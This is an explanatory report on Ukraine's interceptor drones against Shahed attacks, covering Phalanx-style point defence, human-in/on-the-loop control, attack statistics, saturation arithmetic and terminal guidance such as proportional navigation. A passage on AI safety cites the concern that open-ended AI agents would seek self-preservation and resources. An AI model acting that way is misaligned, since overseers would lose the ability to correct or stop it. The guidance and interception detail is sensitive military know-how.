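# Interceptor drones and the move from point defence to autonomous pursuit

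## What point defence is and what it would mean to leave it

Point defence protects one place or vehicle with weapons on or beside it that engage only what comes near. Examples include a gun on a warship, a missile launcher beside an airfield, and a device on a tank that knocks down incoming rockets. Area defence uses longer-ranged weapons to cover a whole region.

Since 2024 Ukraine, and then other countries, have added cheap drones that fly out to meet attacking drones. Human pilots steer most of them, but some now do part of the job with little human steering. It is an open question whether air defence is moving towards machines that roam the sky and look for targets themselves.

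### A gun that fires by itself

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun with six barrels, which the US Navy first put to sea in 1980. It is the last layer of a ship's defences, for threats "that have penetrated other fleet defenses" (U.S. Navy, *MK 15* fact sheet, 2021). On its automatic setting, it works without anyone pulling a trigger. The radar searches for objects, and a computer program works out whether each one is a threat and tracks it. The system then fires the gun, checks whether the target is gone, and stops firing.

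The reason is that there is so little time to act. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a reference page on naval guns, gives the distances for a version that entered service in 1988. The system ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600, and the gun's maximum effective range is about 1,490. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the stretch from 9,100 to 3,600 metres in 18 seconds. Seven seconds later it is within effective range, and five seconds after that it hits the ship. A person could perhaps approve one such shot in that time, but it would be much harder to approve the right shots against six missiles in the right order.

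This is tolerable because the weapon has an engagement envelope, meaning the limits of space, speed, time and target type within which it is able or allowed to fire. On a Phalanx many of those limits are mechanical. The mount turns about 150 degrees to either side, and on the current version the barrels move between 25 degrees below the horizontal and 85 above. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, which is about 20 seconds of shooting at 4,500 rounds a minute. The program also limits the target type, since the automatic setting is for missiles and fast aircraft closing on the ship. If the program makes a mistake, the damage falls within about 5,500 metres, the range of the rounds. The envelope moves with the ship, so the crew control where it goes.

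Phalanx also has a manual setting, in which the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator then fires the gun. This puts a human *in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve each attack. On the automatic setting, which uses the same gun and radar, the human is *on the loop*, meaning that the machine attacks unless the crew use an override to stop it. How much control the override gives them depends on how much time they have to use it, and the missile above reaches the ship 12 seconds after it comes within engagement distance.

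### The Shahed and the drones that chase it

The Shahed 136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, in effect a slow cruise missile with a propeller. Russia uses it under the name Geran-2. It is 3.5 metres long, weighs about 200 kilograms, carries a warhead of 50 kilograms (90 in some later Russian versions) and finds its way by satellite and inertial navigation. Its top speed is around 185 kilometres an hour, so a gun like the Phalanx would have plenty of time to deal with one: a Shahed needs about 70 seconds to cover the 3,600 metres that the missile covers in 12. (Newer jet-powered Gerans are a good deal faster.)

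Ukraine is too large to cover with short-range guns. A gun with an effective range of 1,490 metres protects about seven square kilometres, so covering the whole country would take more than 80,000 guns, and manufacturers had built only about 900 Phalanxes by early 2007. Nobody would try to defend every field, but a drone with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres can reach any power station or apartment block in the country. Ukraine also faces too many drones and missiles to fire an expensive long-range missile at each one. Its forces destroyed more than 8,000 in October 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* puts a PAC-3 missile for the Patriot system at $5 million and a Shahed at $100,000, though other estimates of what a Shahed costs to make are lower.

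An interceptor drone is an uncrewed aircraft built to destroy or disable other aircraft in flight, usually by ramming them or exploding beside them. One model, the Sting, from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, costs a little over $2,000. In *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, Varenikova describes another, SkyFall's P1-Sun Long, as a miniature black rocket with four propellers. At a launch site, the crew sent up a lightweight replica of a Shahed and then launched the interceptor at it. The P1-Sun Long uses AI to help it find and hit Shaheds, but people guided the first interceptors that the Ukrainian army fielded at scale, without AI. When Varenikova wrote, SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, out of thousands of interceptions.

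### Six questions to ask of any air defence

A gun on a ship's deck and a drone over a forest differ in so many ways that it is more useful to compare them with six narrow questions than to ask how autonomous each one is.

1. Where may it go? The answer includes both its physical reach and any boundary that people program in.
2. How long does it stay out? Some interceptors launch only when someone has assigned them a target. Loitering means staying in the air and waiting for one.
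3. Who finds the target? Usually a radar supplies a cue, which is position data that tells the interceptor where to go. In uncued search the interceptor looks with its own sensors and gets no position from outside.
4. Who selects it? Target selection is the decision that a particular object is to be attacked. Seeing an object and deciding to destroy it are separate steps, and legal definitions of autonomous weapons lean heavily on the decision.
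5. What does it do after a miss? It might crash, come home, or turn round for another pass. It might also go after something else, in which case there has been a fresh selection, and it matters who made it.
6. Who can call it off, and until when? A radio command works only while the radio link does, and electronic warfare (jamming or falsifying radio links and satellite navigation) can break the link at the worst moment.

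Here are the answers for a Phalanx on its automatic setting and for an interceptor drone with a pilot and no AI.

| | Phalanx, automatic setting | Piloted interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may go | Nowhere: it stays on its mount | As far as battery and radio link allow |
| How long it stays out | As long as the crew leave it switched on | Until the battery runs down |
| Who finds the target | Its own radar | Radar crews on the ground, then the pilot through the camera |
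| Who selects it | The computer program | A person |
| After a miss | The system checks the result and can keep firing | The pilot decides whether to try again |
| Who can call it off | An operator with the override, in the seconds available | The pilot, while the link holds |

A weapon's ability to move and its ability to select targets on its own are separate properties, and an engineer can supply either without the other. The gun selects its own targets but is fixed to its mount, while the drone can chase a target across kilometres of open sky with a person making every choice.

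In everyday usage, "autonomous" can mean that a weapon selects its own target or that it flies itself to a target a person has selected. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, announced that a company in Brave1, the government's defence technology hub, had automated 95% of the interception process, and that the system had passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region. An operator watches targets move in real time, selects one and gives the command to strike. The drone then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and locks on. The news site Censor.NET reported this under the headline *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026). The bullet points at the top of TechRadar's *L’Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* describe the drones as hunting Shaheds without human control, but also describe a human choosing the target. The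 US Navy uses "autonomously" for the Phalanx, a gun that selects its own targets but cannot travel to them.

The 95% figure is not much help either, because Fedorov did not explain what it is a percentage of. It could refer to steps, time or the pilot's workload. The remaining 5% includes the decision about what to attack, which is the part most people care about.

### The claim about where this leads

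The argument for expecting roaming machines goes roughly like this. Attackers send more drones at once than the defence can engage in the time it has, a condition known as saturation. Human crews cannot keep up, so the defenders automate. Once no pilot has to sit with each interceptor, interceptors can stay up longer and look for targets. And a machine that stays up and looks for targets has become a kind of agent. That is a plausible story, and it contains three claims:

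1. Growing numbers of attackers cause more automation.
2. Automation brings persistence (staying out) and search.
3. Persistence and search amount to agency, which here means pursuing a goal over time by choosing one's own targets and actions.

Ukrainian officials say they are automating because of the number of drones in each attack. Fedorov justified the Kharkiv system by the need to respond faster to massive attacks, and TechRadar adds that large waves can overwhelm both conventional air defences and human reactions. This is good evidence of what the officials intend, but weaker evidence that the machines can handle a mass attack, because, as TechRadar points out, no independent technical evaluation is public. Speed and jamming are also reasons to automate. The Phalanx became automatic because anti-ship missiles are fast, which matters even when there is only one missile. And if the radio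 link tends to fail near the target, the drone has to steer itself over the last stretch even against a single Shahed. Better evidence that numbers cause automation would be a case that neither speed nor jamming already explains.

The step from automation to persistence and search looks less certain, and the Phalanx is a counterexample. Over more than four decades the Navy has given it better radar, longer barrels and a thermal camera. Engineers have also combined its sensors with a missile launcher to make SeaRAM, which, as Kunstmann notes, reaches beyond the range of the gun. These changes improved accuracy and reach, but the weapon still sits on the deck. The Phalanx shows that a defence can become thoroughly automatic without leaving the site it defends, though one gun does not settle what will happen with drones, which can already fly.

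Gaps in radar coverage could also be the reason for searching. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's coverage remains far from complete. Where no radar can supply a cue, someone or something has to go and look, and a human pilot with a camera can do that too. If these gaps are the cause, better radar coverage would reduce the searching.

Whether persistence and search amount to agency depends partly on how strictly one reads the definition. A landmine persists for years and nobody thinks it is an agent, but a Phalanx on automatic is a harder case. It can stay on watch for long periods, it searches with its own radar, and it selects targets with the goal of keeping anything from hitting the ship. By the letter of the definition it already has a little agency, though it can only choose to turn, fire and stop. A drone that could pick where to look, drop one target for a better one and judge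 when to go home would have far more choices. It therefore makes sense to treat agency as a matter of degree, and to ask how much each new system widens the machine's choices and whether its designers meant it to.

The answer matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Much of the field's worry is about agents with open-ended goals, because such agents would have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources whatever their goal was. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could instead consist of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Self-preservation and resource-gathering would only get in the way of such a service. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the model still fitted AI quite well, although language models had diverged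 from anything he had anticipated. He does mention missile guidance and the launching of defensive missiles, but as examples of tactical tasks where speed favours giving machines control, unlike strategic decisions, which leaders have the time, and good reason, to keep for themselves. He does not compare the Phalanx to a bounded service, though the gun fits the description well. If the pressure of mass attacks did turn weapons like it into roaming hunters, that would be some evidence that bounded services do not stay bounded under pressure from an enemy. The evidence would be limited, because Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents among his services, and an interceptor that searches for an hour and then runs out of battery is still bounded in time and resources. It would be a more serious problem for his view if the engagement envelope kept widening because each widening shot down more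 drones.

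## Russia's mass drone attacks and Ukraine's piloted interceptors

Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, firing fewer than ten that month and about 250 in October, according to *The Geography of Coercion* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first mass raid on Kyiv, on 17 October 2022, consisted of 28 drones, five of which hit the city, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). In May 2026 Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said in an interview that Russia had just launched more than 1,300 drones in 24 hours (The War Zone, *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*).

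### How much the attacks grew

The military analyst Dmytro Zhmailo, writing in Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), puts the number of Shaheds launched by Russia at about 2,800 in 2023 and over 41,500 from January to July 2026, a rise from 8 a day to 196 a day. Much of the increase came within six months. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts launches at an average of around 130 a week before September 2024 and a peak of about 1,100 a week in the six months that followed.

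*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 54,538 launches of Shahed-type drones in 2025. Ukraine's defence ministry gives roughly 54,000, as quoted in NDTV's *Game Of Drones*. British estimates for November and December, published in Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026), are within 1% of Anokhin's. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because CSIS and Anokhin both use official Ukrainian data and the British may do so too.

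Zhmailo's 2026 figure is also consistent with the monthly counts. The Air Force detected about 5,300 targets in February and 6,600 in March, some of them missiles, according to Online.ua's *March 2026. Ukrainian air defense shot down almost 6 thousand Russian drones* (2026). For April, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) gives 6,583. Adding the next three months from the table below brings the total to about 36,900. That leaves 4,600 for January, which is plausible given the 5,131 in December.

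| Month in 2026 | Drones launched | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May | 8,150 | 94% |
| June | 5,749 | 92% |
| July | 4,515 | 90% |
| August | 5,004 | 86% |
| September | 6,438 | 87% |
| October | 6,076 | 87% |
| November | 6,421 | 82% |

The figures up to October come from *Росія розширила список засобів терору для ударів по Україні* (Obozrevatel, 2026), a monthly analysis on a Ukrainian news site. The November figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that adds up the Air Force's daily reports.

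Many of the drones in these totals are decoys, such as the Gerbera, which carry little or no explosive. Anokhin estimates that 59% of the 2025 total were strike drones, and the institute's April figure implies 66%. But Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air defences cannot tell a decoy from an attack drone. Decoys therefore take up crews' time just as attack drones do, so the total is the right measure of the defenders' workload.

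The growth has also been uneven. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) noted that launches had levelled off at roughly 5,000 a month from May 2025, and Anokhin suspected that Russia had reached a limit on production or components. Launches reached a record a year later, then fell by almost half in two months.

Owl Insight's November total of 6,421 drones is probably too low, so it is doubtful that the attacks peaked in May 2026. Owl Insight describes the attacks it counts as night-time ones. Ukraine's General Staff counted 3,519 drones from 1 to 10 November (Interfax-Ukraine, *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs*) and over 1,900 from 22 to 28 November (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*). Subtracting both from Owl Insight's total leaves about 1,000 for the other 13 days, or fewer than 80 a day, yet Owl Insight's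 own lowest figure is 96. The missing drones probably flew in daylight, since Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) describes almost continuous waves against Kyiv through the day, whereas Russia used to attack only at night. If the other 13 days resembled 22 to 28 November, the month's total would be about 9,000, a new record, though this is a guess.

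October has a similar problem. The General Staff's count, in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), is 6,473 launched and 4,859 destroyed. That is 75%, against 87% in the table, so either one drone in four got past or one in eight. (The figure of more than 8,000 drones and missiles destroyed that month, mentioned earlier, must cover a wider class of targets, because it exceeds both totals for launches.)

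Drone activity can also rise faster in one place than across the country. The Ukrainian outlet Texty detected more than 630 drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October 2026, twice as many as a year before, according to Rannou (2026), in *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv*. Crews outside Kyiv had to deal with this doubling, although launches against the whole country from August to October rose by only about 16% over the same year.

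### Trucks with machine guns, and too few missiles

Ukraine's first cheap defence against the drones was the mobile fire group, a small team with a machine gun on a pickup truck. According to CSIS, tens of thousands of acoustic sensors pick up the noise of drone engines, and a shared system called DELTA combines the reports and helps commanders direct the response. The team drives to a spot on a drone's expected path and shoots at the drone as it flies over.

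Mobile groups have little time to fire. If a group's gun is effective out to 1.5 kilometres, a Shahed flying at 185 kilometres an hour is in range for just under a minute when it passes directly over the truck, and for less time otherwise. A pickup on a country road cannot catch up with it afterwards. The group therefore has to be in the right place beforehand, and Russia has made that place harder to predict. Anokhin reports more Shaheds with cameras and radio modems that let operators change the route in flight. Mobile groups are still part of the defence, and the army is giving some of them shoulder-fired missiles, as UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports.

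Helicopters can follow a Shahed, and their crews destroyed 379 strike drones in March 2026, according to The Public's *За місяць українські перехоплювачі знищили понад 2,3 тисячі повітряних цілей*. Russia, however, launched about that many every two days.

Large missiles have the reach and speed to intercept drones, but Ukraine does not have enough of them, which is a separate problem from their price. Frontliner gives the maximum output of PAC-3 missiles for the Patriot system as 52 a month. Ukraine needs the PAC-3 to stop ballistic missiles, and Russia fires more than 100 of those at it each month. Even if Lockheed Martin had given Ukraine all the PAC-3s it made in May 2026 for free, and Ukraine had fired every one at a drone, it would have stopped at most 52 of that month's 8,150 drones.

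Hits rose mostly because Russia launched more drones, not because the older defences collapsed. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) reports that about 14% of Shaheds got through on average up to May 2024. In Anokhin's data for 2025, hits came to 13% of all launches, but about 23% of strike drones. If 14% of 2,800 drones get through in a year, that is about 390 hits. In 2025 there were 7,263 hits.

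### The Brave1 contest and what came out of it

In April 2024 Brave1 opened a competition for purpose-built interceptor drones. According to Defence24, entries had to engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour and up to 1,500 metres high, work with existing detection systems, and be suitable for mass production. A Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so a drone that only met the minimum specification could catch a slow reconnaissance aircraft but not a Shahed in level flight.

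Dozens of companies and volunteer groups entered, and the better designs soon exceeded the specification. By May 2026 Hrytseniuk counted more than 150 Ukrainian companies making interceptors, able to make over 2,000 a day between them. Butterworth-Hayes, who compiled a catalogue of the world's interceptor drones, puts Ukraine's 2025 output at 100,000, or about 270 a day.

The Sting is a bullet-shaped quadcopter. Butterworth-Hayes lists a top speed of 343 kilometres an hour, an engagement range of up to 25 kilometres and a price of around $2,100. The P1-SUN is flown manually and has a 3D-printed body, a ceiling of 5 kilometres and a listed top speed of 450 kilometres an hour. Its manufacturer also makes the AI-assisted P1-Sun Long. According to Defence24, a typical interceptor costs $1,000 to $2,000.

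*Drone Saturation* puts the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, and Frontliner puts it at $50,000 to $70,000. A Sting costs far less than either estimate, but the fairer comparison is the cost per kill, because the defender also pays for the misses. If one Sting in three hits (an invented rate), each kill costs $6,300. That is much less than a $35,000 Shahed but more than a Gerbera decoy, which Frontliner prices at $2,000 to $3,000. Crews often cannot tell which one they are chasing, so decoys reduce the defender's cost advantage, though far less than they would if each one drew a $5 million missile.

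### A piloted interception, step by step

1. **Detection.** A radar team spots the Shahed and passes its position to an interceptor crew near its path. Acoustic sensors can give earlier warning of the direction. Drone operators from the Signum battalion told NDTV that one team usually covers a radius of 15 to 20 kilometres. A Shahed flying straight over the team spends 10 to 13 minutes inside that circle, and one that clips the edge spends much less.

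2. **Launch and climb.** The interceptor goes up. Butterworth-Hayes lists one Ukrainian model that climbs a kilometre in 23 seconds, so at that rate a target at 2,000 metres is under a minute away vertically. Most of the flight is spent covering horizontal distance.

3. **Approach.** The pilot watches the drone's video through goggles or on a ground station and flies towards the position that the radar team gives. The Signum operators put the Sting's cruising speed at 150 to 170 kilometres an hour, which gives it more than 30 kilometres of range. That is slower than the Shahed. Flying faster shortens the range, so it pays to launch early, get near the Shahed's path at cruising speed, and save the battery for a sprint.

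4. **Search.** Radar can bring the interceptor to the right area, but the pilot still has to find the target on the camera, as Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, explains. At night that means a thermal camera, which shows the Shahed's heat against the sky. For one interceptor, the Bullet, Butterworth-Hayes gives a recognition range of up to 600 metres. A Shahed flies 51 metres every second, so a radar position that is ten seconds old is already wrong by 500 metres. This step is also where the weather does most damage. Low cloud, fog or rain can hide a target that the radar sees perfectly well.

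5. **Chase.** The pilot closes in from behind. Moskalenko says that a margin of about 30 kilometres an hour over the old Shaheds was enough to catch them. With that margin, closing the last kilometre takes two minutes, and the Shahed flies another 6 kilometres in the meantime. A Sting doing 300 closes the same gap in about half a minute, over 1.6 kilometres. (Against jet-powered drones there may be no margin at all.)

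6. **Impact or detonation.** The collision or the blast usually knocks off a wing or the engine. If the pilot misses and has battery left, there may be time for another pass. The Signum operators blame most misses on inexperienced pilots.

Piloted interceptors depend on a radio link. Electronic warfare causes most interceptor losses, according to Defence24, and Russia has started mounting jammers on its Shahed drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) describes this as the latest in a series of countermeasures, after rear-view cameras that let operators watch for interceptors and air-to-air missiles for use against helicopters. The jamming gets stronger as the interceptor approaches, so it is worst in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs the video feed.

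When the link holds, it can work over very long distances. Hrytseniuk said that Ukrainian pilots can now fly interceptors from anywhere in the world, and that one on a business trip could do it from New York. Pilots do not have to sit beside the launch site, so one assigned to a quiet region can help when Russia attacks Odesa. This makes better use of Ukraine's pilots, but each interceptor in the air still needs its own pilot.

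### What the interception totals count

In April 2026 Fedorov announced that interceptors had shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March, twice as many as in February. *Interceptor drones destroyed record 33,000 Russian UAVs in March* (Levytska, 2026) lists Molniya, Zala and Orlan drones among them, as well as Shahed and Gerbera. The Molniya is a cheap front-line attack drone, while the Zala and Orlan do reconnaissance.

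In the same month, the Air Force detected about 6,600 long-range targets and stopped 5,935 by all methods combined. Even if interceptor drones had stopped all of those, at least 27,000 of Fedorov's 33,000 must have been other targets. Most of what interceptors shot down that month was therefore front-line drones. Shooting those down is a real military achievement, but it is a different task from protecting a power station from a night raid.

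Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, gave a much smaller number for March, saying interceptors had destroyed over 2,300 targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026). The 55% rise implies a February total of just under 1,500. The Signum operators told NDTV that interceptors had reportedly downed more than 1,500 Shaheds in February. The similar totals suggest that Syrskyi was counting Shahed-type drones, or something close to that.

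By Syrskyi's figure, interceptors accounted for 39% of everything the Air Force reported as stopped in March. NDTV cites a figure of about 70% of Shahed kills in January. Decoys could explain part of the gap. If a third of the stopped targets were decoys and Syrskyi's count included none of them, interceptors' share of the rest would be 58%. The remaining difference may be because the two sources counted different areas or units.

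RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* (2026) attributes to Reuters a total of about 1,500 Russian drones shot down by interceptors. In June 2026 this was far too low a total for all interceptors, because they had destroyed more than that in March alone. NDTV gives the same number as the total for the Sting only, so the figure may originally have covered just that model.

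In Anokhin's table, interceptions equal launches minus hits, so they include drones lost to jamming as well as those rammed by pilots. The General Staff's 83% for late November also includes jammed drones. These percentages are useful for judging how many drones got through, but they don't measure how well interceptor crews perform.

### A saturation example with invented numbers

Suppose a number of crews can reach the route of a raid. The most they can shoot down, on average, is:

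interceptions ≤ crews × attempts per crew during the raid × probability that an attempt succeeds

It is an upper limit because it assumes that every crew always has a target in reach, no two crews chase the same Shahed, and no crew runs out of interceptors. The number of attackers does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit stays the same however many drones Russia sends.

Every number in this example is invented. Twenty crews face a raid that lasts an hour. Each interception attempt takes 15 minutes, including preparing the next interceptor, so each crew gets four. Four in ten attempts succeed, so the crews can stop at most 20 × 4 × 0.4 = 32 drones. In theory, they could stop a raid of 30. In a raid of 100, at least 68 drones would get past them, and any additional drones Russia sent would get through too.

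| Case (all numbers invented) | Crews | Attempts each | Success rate | Most interceptions | Get past, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 32 | 68 |
| Half as many crews again | 30 | 4 | 0.4 | 48 | 52 |
| Better success rate | 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 48 | 52 |
| One operator supervises three interceptors | 20 | 12 | 0.4 | 96 | 4 |
| The same, but less accurate | 20 | 12 | 0.25 | 60 | 40 |

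Adding ten crews or raising the success rate to 0.6 would produce the same number of interceptions here. Ukraine can keep adding crews for as long as it can find and train people, but the success rate cannot go above 1, so these 20 crews can make at most 80 interceptions.

Letting one operator supervise three interceptors beats both alternatives. The success rate would have to fall to a third of its old value, about 0.13, before the operator did no better than a pilot flying one drone at a time. This is the best numerical argument for automation, and it does not require the machine to fly better than a person, only well enough that the operator does not have to watch it constantly.

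The supply of interceptors and radar cues then becomes the limit. Twenty operators making 12 attempts each in an hour use 240 interceptors, worth about $500,000 at the Sting's price, and need 240 cues. If the radar teams can supply only 120 cues in that time, the crews can stop at most 48 drones, the same as with ten more crews and no automation. Because radar is now the constraint, a designer might start to consider drones that find targets for themselves.

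The timing of an attack matters as much as its size. The same 100 drones spread over five hours would meet up to 400 interception attempts, enough for 160 interceptions, and would not saturate the defence. Continuous waves through the day work differently, by depriving crews of sleep and using up their stocks.

Geography also limits how many crews can engage a raid. If each crew covered a radius of 15 to 20 kilometres, and their circles fitted together without gaps or overlaps, between 480 and 850 crews would cover Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres. Covering the same area with Phalanx guns would take more than 80,000 of them. But with that many crews, only one could reach each point. Russia chooses the route, and if it sends 100 drones through the circles of 20 crews, crews on the other side of the country can help only if they can remotely fly interceptors launched along the route.

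### Numbers, cost, jamming or pilots?

The formula shows how numbers could push a defence towards automation, but not that they did. At least three rival explanations exist, and they predict different things.

Ukraine wanted interceptor drones because air defence missiles were expensive and scarce. Hrytseniuk says that when Ukraine did not have enough of them, "we invented interceptors". The dates support him. Brave1 opened its contest in April 2024, about five months before the big rise in launches began, so the surge cannot have started the programme. But cost does not explain automation well, because a piloted Sting already solves the cost problem and a computer that recognises targets makes each drone more expensive.

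Jamming gives engineers a reason to automate only the last part of an interceptor's flight, whatever the size of the raid. A pilot would still fly the rest, so each interceptor would still need its own pilot. If jamming is the reason for automation, then automation should appear first where jamming is heaviest, and should be unnecessary with a control link that Russia could not jam.

A shortage of trained pilots would also encourage automation, even against small raids, because a crew has to be on duty wherever a raid might come. The evidence for the shortage is mostly indirect. Factories can make over 2,000 interceptors a day, Defence24 reports that Ukraine is expanding crews and training, and operators say that drones "do not shoot anything down" without well-trained teams. If the shortage is the main pressure to automate, designers should concentrate on making the drone easy for a beginner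 to fly, and training and remote piloting should both ease that pressure.

If the number of drones is the main pressure, the important change is letting one operator supervise several interceptors at once, which should help most in the largest raids. In that case, crews would also be fully occupied when drones get past them. The number of drones also affects whether Ukraine can afford to use missiles and whether it has enough pilots. A $5 million missile is affordable against a handful of Shaheds, and there would be plenty of pilots if Russia sent ten drones a week.

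The attack data so far don't support the simplest version of the numbers argument, that sheer quantity beats the defence. May 2026 had the most drones of any month in the table, but also the highest share stopped, at 94%. By August, with about 3,000 fewer drones, that share had fallen to 86%. The switch to jet-powered drones is a more obvious cause of the fall. Anokhin also found that only about 5% of the drones hit in some of the largest raids of 2025, while the rate reached 40 to 50% on days with 100 to 200 drones.

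Saturation may still be a real effect. Large raids contain more decoys, and many of their drones fly deep into Ukraine past one defender after another, while smaller attacks often target cities near the front, where there is little warning. Anokhin also thinks the large raids are mainly meant to exhaust the air defences so that missiles get through, in which case the damage from saturation would appear almost entirely in the missile figures. May's 94% may also be high because Ukraine had already built so many interceptors. The monthly totals are not enough to separate these explanations.

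Records of individual interception attempts could help show why Shaheds got past. For each one, they would need to include whether a crew was in range, whether it was already busy, whether it received a cue, and whether it lost the video link or just missed. Busy crews would suggest there were too few crews for the number of drones, lost video would suggest jamming, and frequent misses by new pilots would suggest poor training. If a crew was free but never received a cue, the problem was detection. The Signum operators call early detection the most important factor. If detection is the main problem, giving each pilot three interceptors would not help much.

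The Phalanx was made automatic because of the need for speed, which also matters for Ukraine's interceptors. Hrytseniuk said that Ukraine mostly keeps the human on the loop because waiting for a person to approve each decision lowers the hit rate.

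## Interceptors that steer their own final approach

Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of an interceptor's flight, once the target is in view. This stretch is the obvious one to automate because jamming is worst there and the pilot has the least time to correct a mistake.

### From camera image to steering command

The process starts with a camera in the nose, usually a thermal one at night. A neural network trained on many images of Shaheds searches each frame, draws a box around anything that resembles one, and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, smooths out the jitter, and estimates the target's position when the network finds nothing. A steering law converts the target's position into a turn, the autopilot adjusts the motors or control surfaces to make it, and the cycle repeats with the next frame.

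If the interceptor does not ram the target, a proximity fuze can detonate the charge when the two are close enough. On some Ukrainian drones, the pilot can detonate the charge manually, according to Delo.ua's *Дроны начинают сбивать "Шахеды" почти самостоятельно*.

A single camera is good at measuring direction and bad at measuring distance. One way round this is to assume that the target has a known width, as van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, did:

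distance = focal length in pixels × true width ÷ width in the image

The camera had a focal length of about 1,108 pixels and produced an image 1,280 pixels wide. A small aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan appears 19 pixels wide at 100 metres and less than 4 pixels wide at 500. At 500 metres, a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by more than 100 metres. A target seen at an angle also looks narrower, and therefore farther away, than it is.

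### Why proportional navigation produces a collision

The classic steering law for missiles is proportional navigation:

a = N × V × R

Here a is the sideways acceleration that the interceptor should produce, and N is a constant, commonly between 3 and 5. V is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance to the target shrinks. R is the rate, in radians per second, at which the line of sight from the interceptor to the target rotates.

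Proportional navigation makes the interceptor turn until its bearing to the target stops changing. Sailors use the same principle to avoid accidents. If another ship gets closer while staying on the same compass bearing, the two ships will collide unless one turns away. When a Shahed crosses from left to right, the interceptor's line of sight to it swings to the right. The interceptor turns right to aim ahead of the Shahed, which slows the swing. Once the swing stops, the interceptor flies straight to the point where the two paths meet, without its computer having to work out where the Shahed is going.

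The constant N determines how quickly the rotation R dies away. If the target flies straight, R is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power N − 2. With N = 3, R halves every time the distance halves. With N = 2, R stays the same, so the interceptor is still turning when it arrives. With N below 2, R increases as the target gets nearer, until the interceptor cannot turn hard enough.

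A simpler alternative is pure pursuit, which keeps the nose pointed at the target. It tends to end in a tail chase because the interceptor always aims at where the target is now. But it keeps the target in the middle of the picture. This matters when the camera cannot swivel, because aiming ahead of the target puts it off to one side, where the interceptor may lose it.

*ISB-NMPC* (2026) addresses another problem with quadcopters, which have to tilt to accelerate. A fixed camera tilts with the drone, so the harder the drone accelerates towards the target, the closer the target gets to the edge of the image. The drone can bring the target back to the centre by accelerating less, but then it flies more slowly.

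### What 50 milliseconds costs

The camera, the neural network and the tracker all take time, so the steering law works from a picture that is slightly out of date. The table uses an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour and a Shahed flying at 185.

| | Tail chase | Head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 115 km/h (32 m/s) | 485 km/h (135 m/s) |
| Distance closed in 50 milliseconds | 1.6 m | 6.7 m |
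| Time to cover the last 500 m | 16 s | 3.7 s |
| Sideways acceleration needed if the line of sight rotates at 2° a second (N = 3) | 3.3 m/s² | 14 m/s² |

Ihor Yevchynets, technical director of the Ukrainian company DoD Solution, told the press that a delay of a few tens of milliseconds can cause a miss, because the drone moves several metres in that time. That agrees with the figures in the head-on column. In a tail chase, the interceptor can tolerate about four times as much delay.

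The 6.7 metres lie along the line between the two aircraft, so on a straight approach they would affect the timing of an explosion more than the aim. Delay affects the aim mainly when the interceptor is turning. At a turn rate of 60 degrees a second, the camera's view shifts by 3 degrees in 50 milliseconds. If the computer combines the old picture with the interceptor's new heading, it will misplace a target 100 metres away by about 5 metres to one side. It can correct for this if it records where the camera was pointing for every frame and knows the delay accurately.

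### Results from flight tests

Steering is fairly easy when the computer already has the target's position. In *Acceleration-Based Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs for Guidance Applications* (2026), a small aircraft used proportional navigation to fly to an imaginary point 600 metres away and missed by 0.58 metres. The point was stationary, and the aircraft had its coordinates.

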